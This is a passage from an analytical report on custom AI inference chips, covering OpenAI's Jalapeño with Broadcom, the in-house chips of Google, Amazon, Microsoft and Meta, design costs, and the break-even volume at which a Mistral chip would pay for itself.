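Physical design turns the logic into a drawing of the silicon. Engineers decide where each block goes, and software places billions of transistors and the wires between them. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a signal has about 0.6 billionths of a second to get from one storage element to the next. If a path is too slow, engineers have to move blocks closer together, use bigger transistors or change the logic, and any of these can create a new problem elsewhere. They also have to avoid hot spots and deliver enough power to every part of the chip. If they can't solve all these problems,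 the chip runs slower or misses its tape-out date.

Most of this work needs experience with a particular manufacturing process, which is the main thing model developers get from a design partner. OpenAI credits Broadcom with Jalapeño's "silicon implementation". Fortune (2026) reports that the foundry is TSMC. TSMC uses a 3-nanometre process to make the main processor, which is about as large as its machines can print in one piece. A smaller chip beside it handles the outside connections.

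At tape-out, the company sends the drawings to the foundry. The foundry then makes a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. At 3 nanometres, a set costs tens of millions of dollars. From then on, even a small correction requires new masks and months of waiting.

### The first chips

A foundry needs several months to make an advanced chip because it builds the layers one after another, in hundreds of steps. It then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base, a packaging method TSMC calls CoWoS. OpenAI's November tape-out covered this package as well as the processor. A packaging fault is costly because one bad connection can ruin a good processor and several good stacks of memory.

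Large chips also suffer from defects in the silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is:

share without defects = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre and an area of 8 square centimetres, the share of chips without defects is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The company would have to throw away more than half of its processors if it used only those without defects. Designers therefore include spare parts and switch off the faulty ones. OpenAI did this for Jalapeño's cores and memory channels.

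When the first chips arrive, engineers check the power supply, the clock, the memory and the links, and then run larger and larger programs. By 25 August 2026 OpenAI had spent three months on this, so its first chips must have arrived around May. In June the samples were running at the intended speed and power, whereas many first chips miss one or both targets.

OpenAI still had a second version of Jalapeño made, called B0, which was at the foundry in August. The first version of a chip is usually called A0, and a new letter normally means new masks for the transistors as well as the wiring. Shan and colleagues report that B0 improves performance per watt by about 25% and lets engineers trace what the chip is doing in much more detail. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors in September that Broadcom takes Google's TPUs into production without such repeats. OpenAI also worked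 with Broadcom, but its first chip needed a second version, or at least gained enough from one to justify the cost.

The next step is qualification, in which engineers run many chips at high temperatures and under heavy load for months to find out how often they fail. OpenAI was still doing this in August, and planned to collect reliability data with data centre partners until January 2027. A chip can pass every laboratory test and still fail qualification, because a fault that stops one chip in a thousand each week would stop a system of 2,048 chips about twice a week.

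### What the first chip can do

*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) compares OpenAI's chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. At its best setting, it finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers.

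Jalapeño's advantage per watt depends on which power figure is used. OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. On DeepSeek-R1, this gives 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt for Jalapeño and 11,781 for the GB300, although the GB300 still produced about 20% more tokens per chip. A data centre also has to power the processors, switches and fans around the accelerators. Shan and colleagues put 128 Jalapeños and their host computers at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, while a GB300 in its rack takes about 1.8 kilowatts. With these figures, Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt is about 1.2 times the GB300's, down from 1.7 times.

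The GB300 is also the wrong chip to compare Jalapeño with, because Nvidia's Rubin began shipping to customers before Jalapeño shipped in volume. In SemiAnalysis' comparison with early Rubin results, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and almost the same number per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, which SemiAnalysis says cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and Jalapeño did not. If OpenAI gets a similar gain, its chip will be clearly cheaper to use than Rubin. But these tests used single requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, which are easier to serve than the long sessions of coding agents.

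This is an unusually good result for a first attempt. Shan and colleagues write that first-generation chips are generally not competitive.

### The software is the developer's job

A design partner can help finish the chip, but the model developer has to make its models run well on it. OpenAI started this work before the chip existed. Its engineers wrote a simulator, "chilisim", which let them write and test kernels while the foundry was still making the chip. The simulator's speed predictions were within 5% of what they later measured.

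OpenAI writes these kernels at a very low level, with tests for each, and some are about 3,000 lines long. It first had people work alongside its coding agent, Codex, and then let Codex do more of the work alone. Software improvements more than doubled throughput at some response speeds in less than two weeks, and in eight days the team went from splitting each layer of a model over 8 chips to splitting it over 32.

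Within two months, OpenAI achieved high performance on three open models that were not in its original plan. Mistral would need the same ability from the day its chip arrived. It would also need a serving program, monitoring tools, and people who can respond when a link fails at night.

The developer also has to arrange the rest of the system. For Jalapeño, the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributed the boards and racks. Each rack holds 128 accelerators, and Broadcom's network switches can connect 16 racks into one group.

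### What was running by December 2026

Broadcom shipped Jalapeño chips to OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. According to StatementDog's transcript of the September call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's new TPU and Meta's next chip, but said only that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño. That wording fits Shan and colleagues' statement in late August that OpenAI had nothing beyond engineering samples.

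OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its own computing infrastructure by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems that year. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Broadcom appears to have announced that Jalapeño was processing customers' requests.

On 1 December The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* cited unnamed people who said that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre of SB Energy, which SoftBank controls. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, adds that the site is near Austin, Texas, that this would be the chip's first large deployment, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

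The chip was roughly on the schedule set in the 2025 agreement. The companies had aimed to start installing racks in the second half of 2026, and a small deployment in December would just meet that target. Tan expected OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and over 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects most of the 2027 output at the end of that year. If the 5 gigawatts come on top of the 1.3, OpenAI would still have to install up to 3.7 gigawatts in 2029 to reach 10. Tan also said that the successor was approaching tape-out and that work on a third generation had begun.

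OpenAI still depends on other suppliers. Jalapeño is not for training, and OpenAI says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and others widely for both training and inference. Richard Ho, its vice-president of hardware, told Axios that Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras are also part of its chip supply. None of these statements includes volumes, but Jalapeño's share can only be tiny until 2027.

Cerebras may be the first of the three to be affected by the competition. In February 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras' wafer-sized chips. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first production model on non-Nvidia hardware and generated more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI has since shown the same model running on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens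 per second. That is slightly slower, but Jalapeño can also serve large batches cheaply.

### What Broadcom supplies and charges

On the September call, Tan said that besides engineers, Broadcom supplies ready-made circuits for fast links, experience in combining processors with HBM, and advanced packaging. Broadcom also sells the network switches, and it had already secured the manufacturing supply for its planned sales in 2027 and 2028. Tan argued that Broadcom's experience helps it deliver sooner, since it was shipping Google's TPU 8i before MediaTek, a rival design partner, shipped the TPU 8t, although MediaTek's project started earlier. This is weak evidence because the 8i is an inference chip and the 8t is a training chip, but a slow partner can set a developer back a chip generation.

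A design partner normally charges a fee for the engineering work and earns a margin on each chip. Broadcom doesn't publish its terms with OpenAI. Its semiconductor business had an overall gross margin of about 76% in that quarter, so it charged about $4.20 for every dollar of direct cost. Custom accelerators must have a lower margin, because Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said that their growing share was pulling down the company's gross margin. Even at 50%, a customer would pay double the direct cost. A developer with its own chip avoids Nvidia's margin but pays Broadcom's, which Shan and colleagues call lower "though still high".

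Tan, who was selling the product, claimed that a chip like Jalapeño can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) doesn't report which GPU he meant or whether he was comparing cost per chip or per token. SemiAnalysis' estimate is less favourable, with nearly equal tokens per dollar, at least until OpenAI adds speculative decoding.

OpenAI found it harder to pay for its chips than to design them. In May 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* reported that the companies had announced the deal without working out how OpenAI would pay for it. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips* puts the first phase at 1.3 gigawatts and about $18 billion. According to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, Broadcom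 would finance production only if Microsoft promised to buy about 40% of the chips, and OpenAI manager Sachin Katti called this dependence "financially unattractive" in an internal message. These reports all rely on The Information's unnamed sources and a leaked memo.

At 160 kilowatts for every 128 chips, 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million Jalapeño chips, so $18 billion comes to roughly $17,000 per chip. Mistral's loan came to about $60,000 per GB300, though the $18 billion and the loan may not cover the same equipment.

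In June Broadcom set up a scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance over 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Outside investors buy the equipment, and Broadcom sometimes guarantees part of its later value. The first $35 billion went to Anthropic's TPUs. It is not public whether Microsoft ever agreed to buy its 40%, though OpenAI named Microsoft in June as a data centre partner for the chip.

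Mistral would probably get worse terms than OpenAI. Broadcom wanted a guarantor even for OpenAI, which is far larger than Mistral. OpenAI's first phase alone is more than six times the 200 megawatts that Mistral wants by 2027. Broadcom had six customers for custom accelerators in September and more demand than it could supply. Mistral might have to choose a smaller partner, pay in advance, or both.

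### The fixed design cost

A developer has to pay the fixed cost of designing a chip before it buys any in volume. *Anthropic May Build Its Own AI Chips Amid Shortages*, a news report from April 2026, puts this cost at roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. The real cost depends heavily on which expenses one includes and how much goes wrong. All the amounts in the table are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

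| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own engineers, at $500,000 a year each | 40 for two years: $40 million | 200 for three years: $300 million |
| Design partner's engineering | $150 million | $200 million |
| Licensed blocks, design software and emulators | $60 million | $120 million |
| Masks, at $35 million a set | One set: $35 million | Three sets: $105 million |
| Prototypes, test equipment and first racks | $30 million | $75 million |
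| Total | $315 million | $800 million |

A reasonable estimate for the cost of a first chip is therefore about $300 million to $800 million. The low estimate assumes a small team and a first version good enough to sell or use. OpenAI's second version is enough to rule out the low estimate for Jalapeño. The high estimate includes two corrected versions and the people who write the software, without which the chip would be useless.

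The number of engineers makes the biggest difference. The only public figure for OpenAI's team comes from TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, which reported in September 2025 that 40 people worked under Ho, a former leader of Google's TPU programme. If the figure is right, the team was tiny for such a project, and Broadcom must have supplied much of the labour. The figure also doesn't cover anyone who joined later to write software and run the racks.

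Half a billion dollars is less than 3% of the $18 billion for OpenAI's first phase, but about 60% of what Mistral borrowed for its GPUs in March and around twice Mistral's 2025 revenue. Chip designs also become outdated quickly. OpenAI was developing two more generations before it had deployed the first, so a company with a serious chip programme has to pay most of the fixed cost again every year or two.

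### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic started on a chip of its own two years after OpenAI. In April 2026 NDTV carried a report, based on three unnamed sources, that the company was exploring its own design but had no dedicated team and might still decide only to buy chips. In July The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three unnamed people with direct knowledge, who said that early work had begun and that Anthropic had talked to Samsung about manufacturing.

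Anthropic confirmed its chip design team on 5 August, but not the talks with Samsung. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* describes a job listing that asks for engineers who have "shipped silicon" and offers $320,000 to $485,000 a year. The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* reports that the company wants to design chips and models together so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently. Anthropic has not given a date for its first chip, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Is Hiring Engineers to Build Its Own AI Chips*. The company says its chips will complement those it gets from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

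Anthropic spent years running its models on other companies' custom chips before it hired a chip team. By then its annualised revenue was more than 30 times what Mistral hoped to reach by the end of 2026. Mistral would have to compete with those salaries to hire people who have designed chips before, although engineers in Europe usually earn less.

### How much time AI tools save

AI could change these numbers, and OpenAI says it already has. The company says its own models helped it reach tape-out in nine months by exploring possible designs and speeding up the cycle of changing, measuring and verifying them. Its president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the time saved "was very surprising to us", All About Circuits reports.

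OpenAI has published no estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Broadcom's experience, Ho's years at Google, a fresh start without older software to support, and plenty of money would all have sped up the project. Nine months is about half the usual time for these steps. AI may have saved several months, but it can't have caused the whole difference.

The effect on the circuits is easier to measure. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI said AI had made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the vector units, which handle simpler operations on lists of numbers, 8% smaller. These reductions are useful, but hardly the "massive area reductions" that Brockman describes, in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025), in components that people had already optimised. If these parts took up half the processor, the saving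 would be 4% to 5% of its area.

AI has probably helped most with software. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by its own experts. AI's help with programming also affected the chip's architecture. Jalapeño relies on fetching data at exactly the right moment, which is tedious for people to program. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI could accept this because Codex does that programming. AI may help with verification next. Anthropic plans to build simulations in which Claude learns to test new chip designs, according to SiliconANGLE.

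Mistral could use such tools too, but it would have to rely on its own weaker models or give a competitor's models access to its chip design. A competitor's tools may soon be easy to buy, since OpenAI plans to sell businesses the kind of large-scale Codex system that wrote Jalapeño's kernels.

But AI can't speed up the foundry much or shorten the months needed to show that chips are reliable. Jalapeño's record-breaking design phase took nine months of the roughly three and a half years from the first hires to the bulk of production in late 2027. If Mistral began hiring in January 2027 and matched OpenAI's pace, it could have a few racks in use by mid-2029 and large numbers of chips by mid-2030. By then it would already have had to buy other companies' chips for much of the gigawatt it wants that year.

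## What Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have gained from their own chips

Meta has published the most detailed evidence of what a company can save by designing its own AI chip. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip costs 44% less to own and run than GPUs doing the same work, which is recommending posts and adverts rather than running language models. The Ironwood results showed that Google's TPU serves language models more cheaply than Nvidia's B200 in some tests. The only evidence for Microsoft's chip is the company's own estimate, and Amazon has let one of its two chip families stagnate.

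| Company | Start | Newest chips in December 2026 | Main work | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Began the TPU in 2013, installed it in 2015 | Ironwood in use, TPU 8i and 8t arriving | Google's own services and models, and those of cloud customers | Up to a million TPUs for Anthropic alone |
| Amazon | Announced Inferentia in 2018 and Trainium in 2020 | Trainium3 | Training and inference for cloud customers | Nearly 1 gigawatt for Anthropic due by the end of 2026 |
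| Microsoft | Announced Maia in 2023 | Maia 200, with Maia 300 to follow in 2027 | Inference for its own products | Possibly over a million Maia 300s in 2027 |
| Meta | Announced MTIA in 2023 | MTIA 300, with MTIA 450 to follow in 2027 | Recommendation, then language models | Over 1 gigawatt planned for the year from September 2026 |

All four companies still buy Nvidia's GPUs. Based on a rough estimate from Meta's figures, its own chips will do less than a tenth of its computing.

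### Google

Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). At first they saw no point, because Google's data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. But in 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres. They set out to build an inference chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same money, and bought GPUs for training.

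Google took 15 months to design, check, build and install the first TPU. It saved time by keeping the chip simple. The TPU plugged into existing servers as a GPU card does, and the server sent it only about a dozen kinds of instruction. Google also left out circuits for skipping zeros because they would have taken too long to add.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Intel's Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was also using. They tested six models that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The K80 did badly partly because Google could not collect requests into the large batches that GPUs need while users were waiting for answers. The TPU also did its arithmetic in 8-bit whole numbers, for which the K80 had no special circuits.

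Nobody designing a chip today should expect such an advantage, because Nvidia has since added low-precision arithmetic and circuits for multiplying matrices to its GPUs. In the 2026 tests, Ironwood produced at best 77% more tokens per dollar than the B200, even when priced at Google's own cost. The six models of 2017 were also tiny, with 5 million to 100 million weights each. Mistral Large 4 has about 10,000 times as many as the largest. Even at that size, memory bandwidth limited four of the six. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's speed.

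The first TPU could only run finished models. Google announced a second generation in 2017 that could also train them, and began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. These customers, including Anthropic, have become a large part of the business. Outside demand spreads the design cost over more chips and gives Google a use for any TPUs its own services don't need. Google also rents Nvidia GPUs to cloud customers.

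### Amazon

Amazon acquired its chip designers in 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up. Amazon intended its Inferentia chips for inference and its Trainium chips for training, but customers such as Anthropic now use Trainium for both.

LeMagIT's *Puces IA : contre toute attente, AWS se fournira chez Qualcomm* (2026) reports that Amazon's Inferentia chip had not changed for two years when the company agreed in September 2026 to get inference chips from Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone processors. LeMagIT thinks the agreement casts doubt on Inferentia's future.

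Qualcomm (2026) describes the deal as covering several generations of "customized silicon" for inference, along with optical links for Amazon's data centre networks. The size of Amazon's commitment is less clear. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*, writes that Amazon is committing up to $60 billion through 2036. According to CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*, Amazon receives warrants, which are rights to buy Qualcomm shares at a set price, tied to purchasing milestones that reach $60 billion. On that description, Amazon would have to buy $60 billion worth to earn all the warrants, but it may buy much less. The warrants act as a discount if Qualcomm's share price rises. Qualcomm also plans to use more of Amazon's cloud for its own chip design, so some of the money will return to Amazon.

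The agreement probably means that Inferentia has no future as a separate family. Amazon is still pursuing its own designs, since Trainium4 is on the way and it plans to sell Trainium to other data centre operators. It more likely wants to put its engineers on Trainium and have another company adapt a chip for the rest. If even Amazon does that, Mistral should hesitate to assume that a growing AI company will naturally end up designing its own chip. Mistral could seek a similar arrangement, but a chip company will do much more for a customer that may spend $60 billion.

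### Microsoft

In June 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had delayed mass production of its second chip, Maia 200, by at least six months, into 2026, because of unexpected design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover. A six-month delay matters because Nvidia releases something new about once a year, though delays of that length are not unusual for chips.

Microsoft now runs Maia 200 in its data centres. Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, write in *Maia 200* that the chip has a 30% lower total cost of ownership and uses 15% less energy than any other accelerator the company has. They cite "internal data" but don't give the models, response speeds or prices behind the estimate, so outsiders can't check it.

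Xu and colleagues report that Maia 200 reached up to 96% of its peak speed when multiplying large matrices in 8-bit numbers, a task that resembles prefill. When memory was the limit, as it is in decode, the chip used at most 56% of its bandwidth, which they attribute to the small size of the matrices. They chose not to compare these results directly with a GPU's.

Their only test of a whole language model used Qwen 2.5 7B, which has less than a hundredth of Large 4's weights. They report 2,434 tokens per second for one user on what they describe as one chip. That figure can't be right, because the chip has to read about 16 gigabytes for each token in this test, and at 7 terabytes per second it can do so only about 430 times a second. The figure would fit a group of eight chips.

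If Maia 200 is 30% cheaper, the reason is probably its price and simpler design. Its balance of arithmetic and memory is much like a GPU's, with a ridge point of 674 operations per byte in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with the 584 that Yuan and Long calculated for the B200. So Microsoft has not built the kind of decode chip that Ma and Patterson want.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced Maia 300. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports that the company may install more than a million of them in 2027 for its internal AI services. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) adds that Maia will become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products. Maia 300 uses one Ethernet network for all links between chips, and a prefill chip can send its KV cache to a decode chip over that network.

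Microsoft led the announcement with a tokens-per-watt figure that outside engineers have questioned, according to InfoQ. Such figures depend on whose power one counts, as they did for OpenAI's Jalapeño. Maia 300 is still a plan, and no one can judge before late 2027 whether Microsoft has carried it out.

### How Meta saved 44%

Meta's second-generation chip, MTIA 2i, runs recommendation models. One model picks about ten thousand candidates from a million posts or adverts, a second reduces these to about a hundred, and a third ranks them for the user. Recommendation made up most of Meta's inference work when Coburn and colleagues wrote their paper.

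Meta's chip is small and cheap. It has 256 megabytes of on-chip memory, backed by LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, rather than the HBM a GPU would have. Its power limit is 85 watts. Meta puts 24 in a server, which performs about as well as one with eight GPUs.

Meta ran the same models on both kinds of server in the same regions, using live traffic, and compared response times, errors, prediction accuracy and advertising revenue. The 44% is therefore a measured result, but the measurement is Meta's own. MTIA 2i did between 5% and 90% better in live use than in tests with recorded traffic. User traffic varies, so Meta has to keep spare capacity, and a small idle chip wastes less than a large one.

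The 44% figure is limited evidence about other chips for three reasons. Coburn and colleagues don't name the GPU they used for comparison, so we can't know how a newer one would have done. The figure is an average over the models that Meta launched on MTIA 2i, and Meta kept less suitable models on GPUs. Coburn and colleagues also don't mention what the chip cost to design, although they thank hundreds of contributors.

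Most of the saving comes from cheaper hardware. On nine production models, MTIA 2i did 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as the GPU. Per watt, it did only 0.8 to 1.2 times as much, and on four of the nine models it did less. Meta presumably saved a good deal by not paying a GPU maker's margin, and more by doing without HBM.

### What went wrong in production

LPDDR has no built-in error correction, which uses extra bits to find and repair damaged data. The memory controller on Meta's chip could correct errors, but this would slow the chip down. During the design, Meta's engineers didn't know whether they would need it, and they hoped that a recommendation system could tolerate an occasional wrong number. Of the 1,700 servers they checked, 24% had memory errors, usually on a single card. Some of these errors could ruin a model's output and cost Meta advertising revenue. Meta turned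 error correction on and lost 10% to 15% of the chip's throughput. The 44% saving already includes this loss.

In 2024 engineers found a more obscure fault. Under heavy load, the chip's control processor sometimes tried to read data from the server's memory. The data had to wait behind earlier transfers, which were themselves waiting for the control processor to finish. Neither could proceed, so the server lost contact with the chip. This happened to about 1% of servers in stress tests and about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. Meta worked around it with new firmware (the basic software that controls the chip), which moved the data onto the chip.

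Owning the design helped Meta here. Its engineers released new firmware for the whole fleet of its own chips 23 times that year, but could update the firmware of its GPUs only once or twice. Coburn and colleagues write that a fault like this usually takes much longer to fix in another company's chip.

Moving the models was slow. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models at first did half as much work per dollar on MTIA 2i as on the GPU. Eight months later it did 1.8 times as much, and Meta launched it. Meanwhile, other engineers kept changing the model, until it needed almost seven times as much arithmetic per prediction. One proposed change would have cut the chip's throughput by 90%, because the intermediate results would no longer have fitted in on-chip memory. The engineers rejected it and found another change that improved the predictions about as much. The researchers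 who design Mistral's language models would have to accept the same kind of restriction.

Meta also built circuits into MTIA 2i that it hardly uses. They let the chip skip zeros in a model's weights, compress the weights and convert numbers to 8 bits as it runs. All of these features looked useful during the design, but some made the model's predictions worse or saved too little time to be worth using.

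### Why the saving may not carry over to language models

Meta tried Llama 2 7B, a small language model of its own, on MTIA 2i. Prefill was fast enough, producing the first token within the limit of 600 milliseconds. Decode was too slow for the limit of 60 milliseconds per token, and the formula for memory bandwidth shows why:

time per token ≥ 13.5 gigabytes of weights ÷ 204.8 gigabytes per second = 66 milliseconds

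A B200 has about 39 times the bandwidth and could read the same weights in under 2 milliseconds.

The recommendation models avoid this limit because they keep reusing the same data. In their main networks, over 95% of memory reads come from on-chip memory. A language model with tens of billions of active weights can't do this because the weights don't fit on the chip. A Mistral chip would therefore almost certainly need HBM, the expensive memory that Meta left out.

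Custom chips also face tougher competition on language models, because Nvidia and hundreds of outside engineers work constantly to make those models run faster on GPUs. Few people outside Meta have much reason to tune a GPU for Meta's recommendation models, so a custom chip has more to gain on that kind of work.

Meta's experience is still useful to Mistral because it shows that a company's own chip can be much cheaper than GPUs even if it performs no better per watt, and that much work remains after the chip arrives.

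### Meta's newer chips, and the ones it dropped

Meta's later chips do have HBM. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes four generations it is developing with Broadcom. By March 2026, MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models, was in production, and Meta had finished laboratory tests of MTIA 400. MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for language-model inference. Meta considers memory bandwidth the most important factor in this work, so it doubled the bandwidth from the 400 to the 450 and added another 50% for the 500.

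The first twelve samples of Meta's MTIA 450 chip arrived from TSMC on 1 September, according to 杨 in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. They ran Meta's models on the first day, at speeds within 2% to 3% of the simulations. Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, said the chips run models more efficiently than the products Nvidia now ships, but the article contains no figure for this. The engineers still had months of debugging ahead, and the chip should enter Meta's data centres in the first half of 2027.

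Meta has committed to more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips over the twelve months from September. That would be about 7% of the 14 gigawatts of total computing it is targeting by 2027, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). Most of the rest will have to come from suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD, whose chips Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) lists in the company's fleet alongside its own MTIA chips.

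Meta has also said it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. That is a smaller deployment than it sounds, because half a million 85-watt chips would draw about 43 megawatts, roughly the power available for computing at Mistral's site in Bruyères-le-Châtel.

Meta's programme has had several failures. Its first chip was less viable than the company had hoped. It did well on small recommendation models but worse than the alternatives on larger ones, and TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that Meta decided not to use it widely. In June 2026 Korean media reported that Meta had asked Samsung's chip design division to suspend work on another custom chip. The reason is unclear, according to Farooqui's *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (2026).

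Meta also cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and inference that it had planned for 2028 or 2029. Song gave cost as one of the main reasons. He said a chip that does both jobs is unacceptable for a company installing several gigawatts if it costs about 30% more. His reasoning is a strong argument against a chip to replace all of Mistral's GPUs. An inference chip is more likely to save money, but Mistral would still have to buy accelerators for training.

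Even a company with its own chips may do as well by adding a second supplier. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a study of training at Meta, found that AMD's MI350X matched Nvidia's B200 on production recommendation models after engineers adapted the software and the models. Mistral doesn't do this kind of training, but Meta got that result without designing a chip.

### What Mistral lacks

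Google, Microsoft and Meta each had enough work of their own to fill a large number of chips. Google started designing its own chips because one feature might have forced it to double its data centres, and it knew that six models accounted for almost all of its inference. Mistral's workload is smaller and less predictable, and many of its customers run the models on their own machines.

Having many servers also helps a company find faults. Meta looked for memory errors in 1,700 servers, which held 40,800 chips. The fault that stopped the control processor affected one production server in a thousand. If Mistral had a few hundred servers, it might see such a fault once and never find the cause, or not see it until a customer complained.

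The cloud companies can also rent out computing capacity they don't need. Amazon and Google do this with their own chips. Microsoft can do it indirectly, because every product it moves to Maia frees Nvidia GPUs for its customers. Mistral also rents out GPUs, so it could do the same. But if demand for Mistral's tokens fell short, it would have trouble renting out its own chips, because no outside programmer would have written software for them. Meta could accept this risk because it built its chips for its own services, which billions of people use every day.

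The third difference is that Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford several attempts. Meta got little use from its first chip but saved a lot with its second. Microsoft announced Maia in 2023 and doesn't expect it to become the main system for its products until the third generation. Google has designed eight generations of TPU. A company learns from its first chip which of its assumptions were wrong, but if Mistral spent several hundred million dollars on a chip like Meta's first, it probably couldn't afford a second.

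These companies also pay for software year after year. *KernelEvolve* (2025), an earlier paper on the system that Meta uses to write kernels with AI, explains that public language models contain little information about MTIA, Meta's own chip, because it is almost absent from their training data. Meta has to supply that information itself, whereas the models have already been trained on years of public code for Nvidia's GPUs. AI tools therefore make software for a private chip easier to write, but probably not almost free, and they help Nvidia's customers more.

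### The case for starting later

Mistral would not have to repeat everything the four companies did. Meta designed MTIA 2i before ChatGPT made language models popular, and so designed it for the wrong kind of model. A company starting now knows that its chip must mainly run transformers with many experts and long contexts.

A newcomer can also use software that didn't exist when Google began making its own chips. Meta connects its chips to vLLM through a plug-in that replaces the most important routines, such as attention, with Meta's own versions. vLLM, which is open source, handles the rest, including batching and separating prefill from decode. Mistral already uses vLLM and could do the same.

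A design partner can supply much of the experience that Google and Amazon had to build, as Broadcom did for Meta and for OpenAI, whose first chip was developed quickly. A narrow purpose also saves time. Google built its first TPU quickly because the chip did one job and left the rest to the server. Mistral could build an equally limited chip, perhaps one that only handles decoding for its own models, and keep its Nvidia GPUs for training, prefill and everything else.

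This argument is convincing about speed but weaker about cost, because the quickest recent programmes had earlier chips or experience to build on. Meta says it can bring out a new chip about every six months, which it does by reusing parts of earlier chips and putting three generations in the same racks. OpenAI's hardware chief had led Google's TPU programme. Mistral could hire one or two such people, and a partner like Broadcom would bring its own library of parts, but Mistral would still have no previous chip of its own to improve.

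Designing a chip for a narrow purpose is also riskier now than it was for Google in 2013. The first TPU had such a large advantage that it could have lost most of it and still been worth building. A language-model chip that starts out 20% or 30% cheaper than a GPU can lose its whole advantage through one change in model design or a delay as long as Microsoft's. Meta writes that its hardware often reaches production two years after its engineers predicted the workload, and that the workload may have shifted substantially by then. Meta has responded by releasing chips more often, which only a company with a great deal of work for each chip can afford.

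## How many chips Mistral would need for its own design to pay

Mistral would have to replace roughly 31,000 Nvidia GPUs with its own chip before the savings covered the cost of designing it. This is a middle estimate, and plausible inputs give a range of 12,000 to 100,000. The computing capacity Mistral is targeting for 2027 would not include enough suitable work to replace that many GPUs. Its 2030 target would include plenty, but Mistral would have to fill most of that capacity before its own chip was ready.

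### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of chips at which the total saving equals the fixed design cost:

break-even volume = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip over its life

If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $15,000, Mistral needs about 33,000 chips. The saving has to allow for any difference in performance:

saving per chip = (work done relative to the GPU × lifetime cost of the GPU) − lifetime cost of the own chip

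SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs its owner $2.36 an hour, or about $82,700 over four years. If Mistral's chip costs $40,000 over the same period and does as much work, each one saves $42,700, and Mistral breaks even at about 11,700 chips. If it does only 60% as much work, each one saves $9,600, and Mistral needs about 52,000. A moderate shortfall in speed therefore changes the break-even number far more than any likely error in the design budget.

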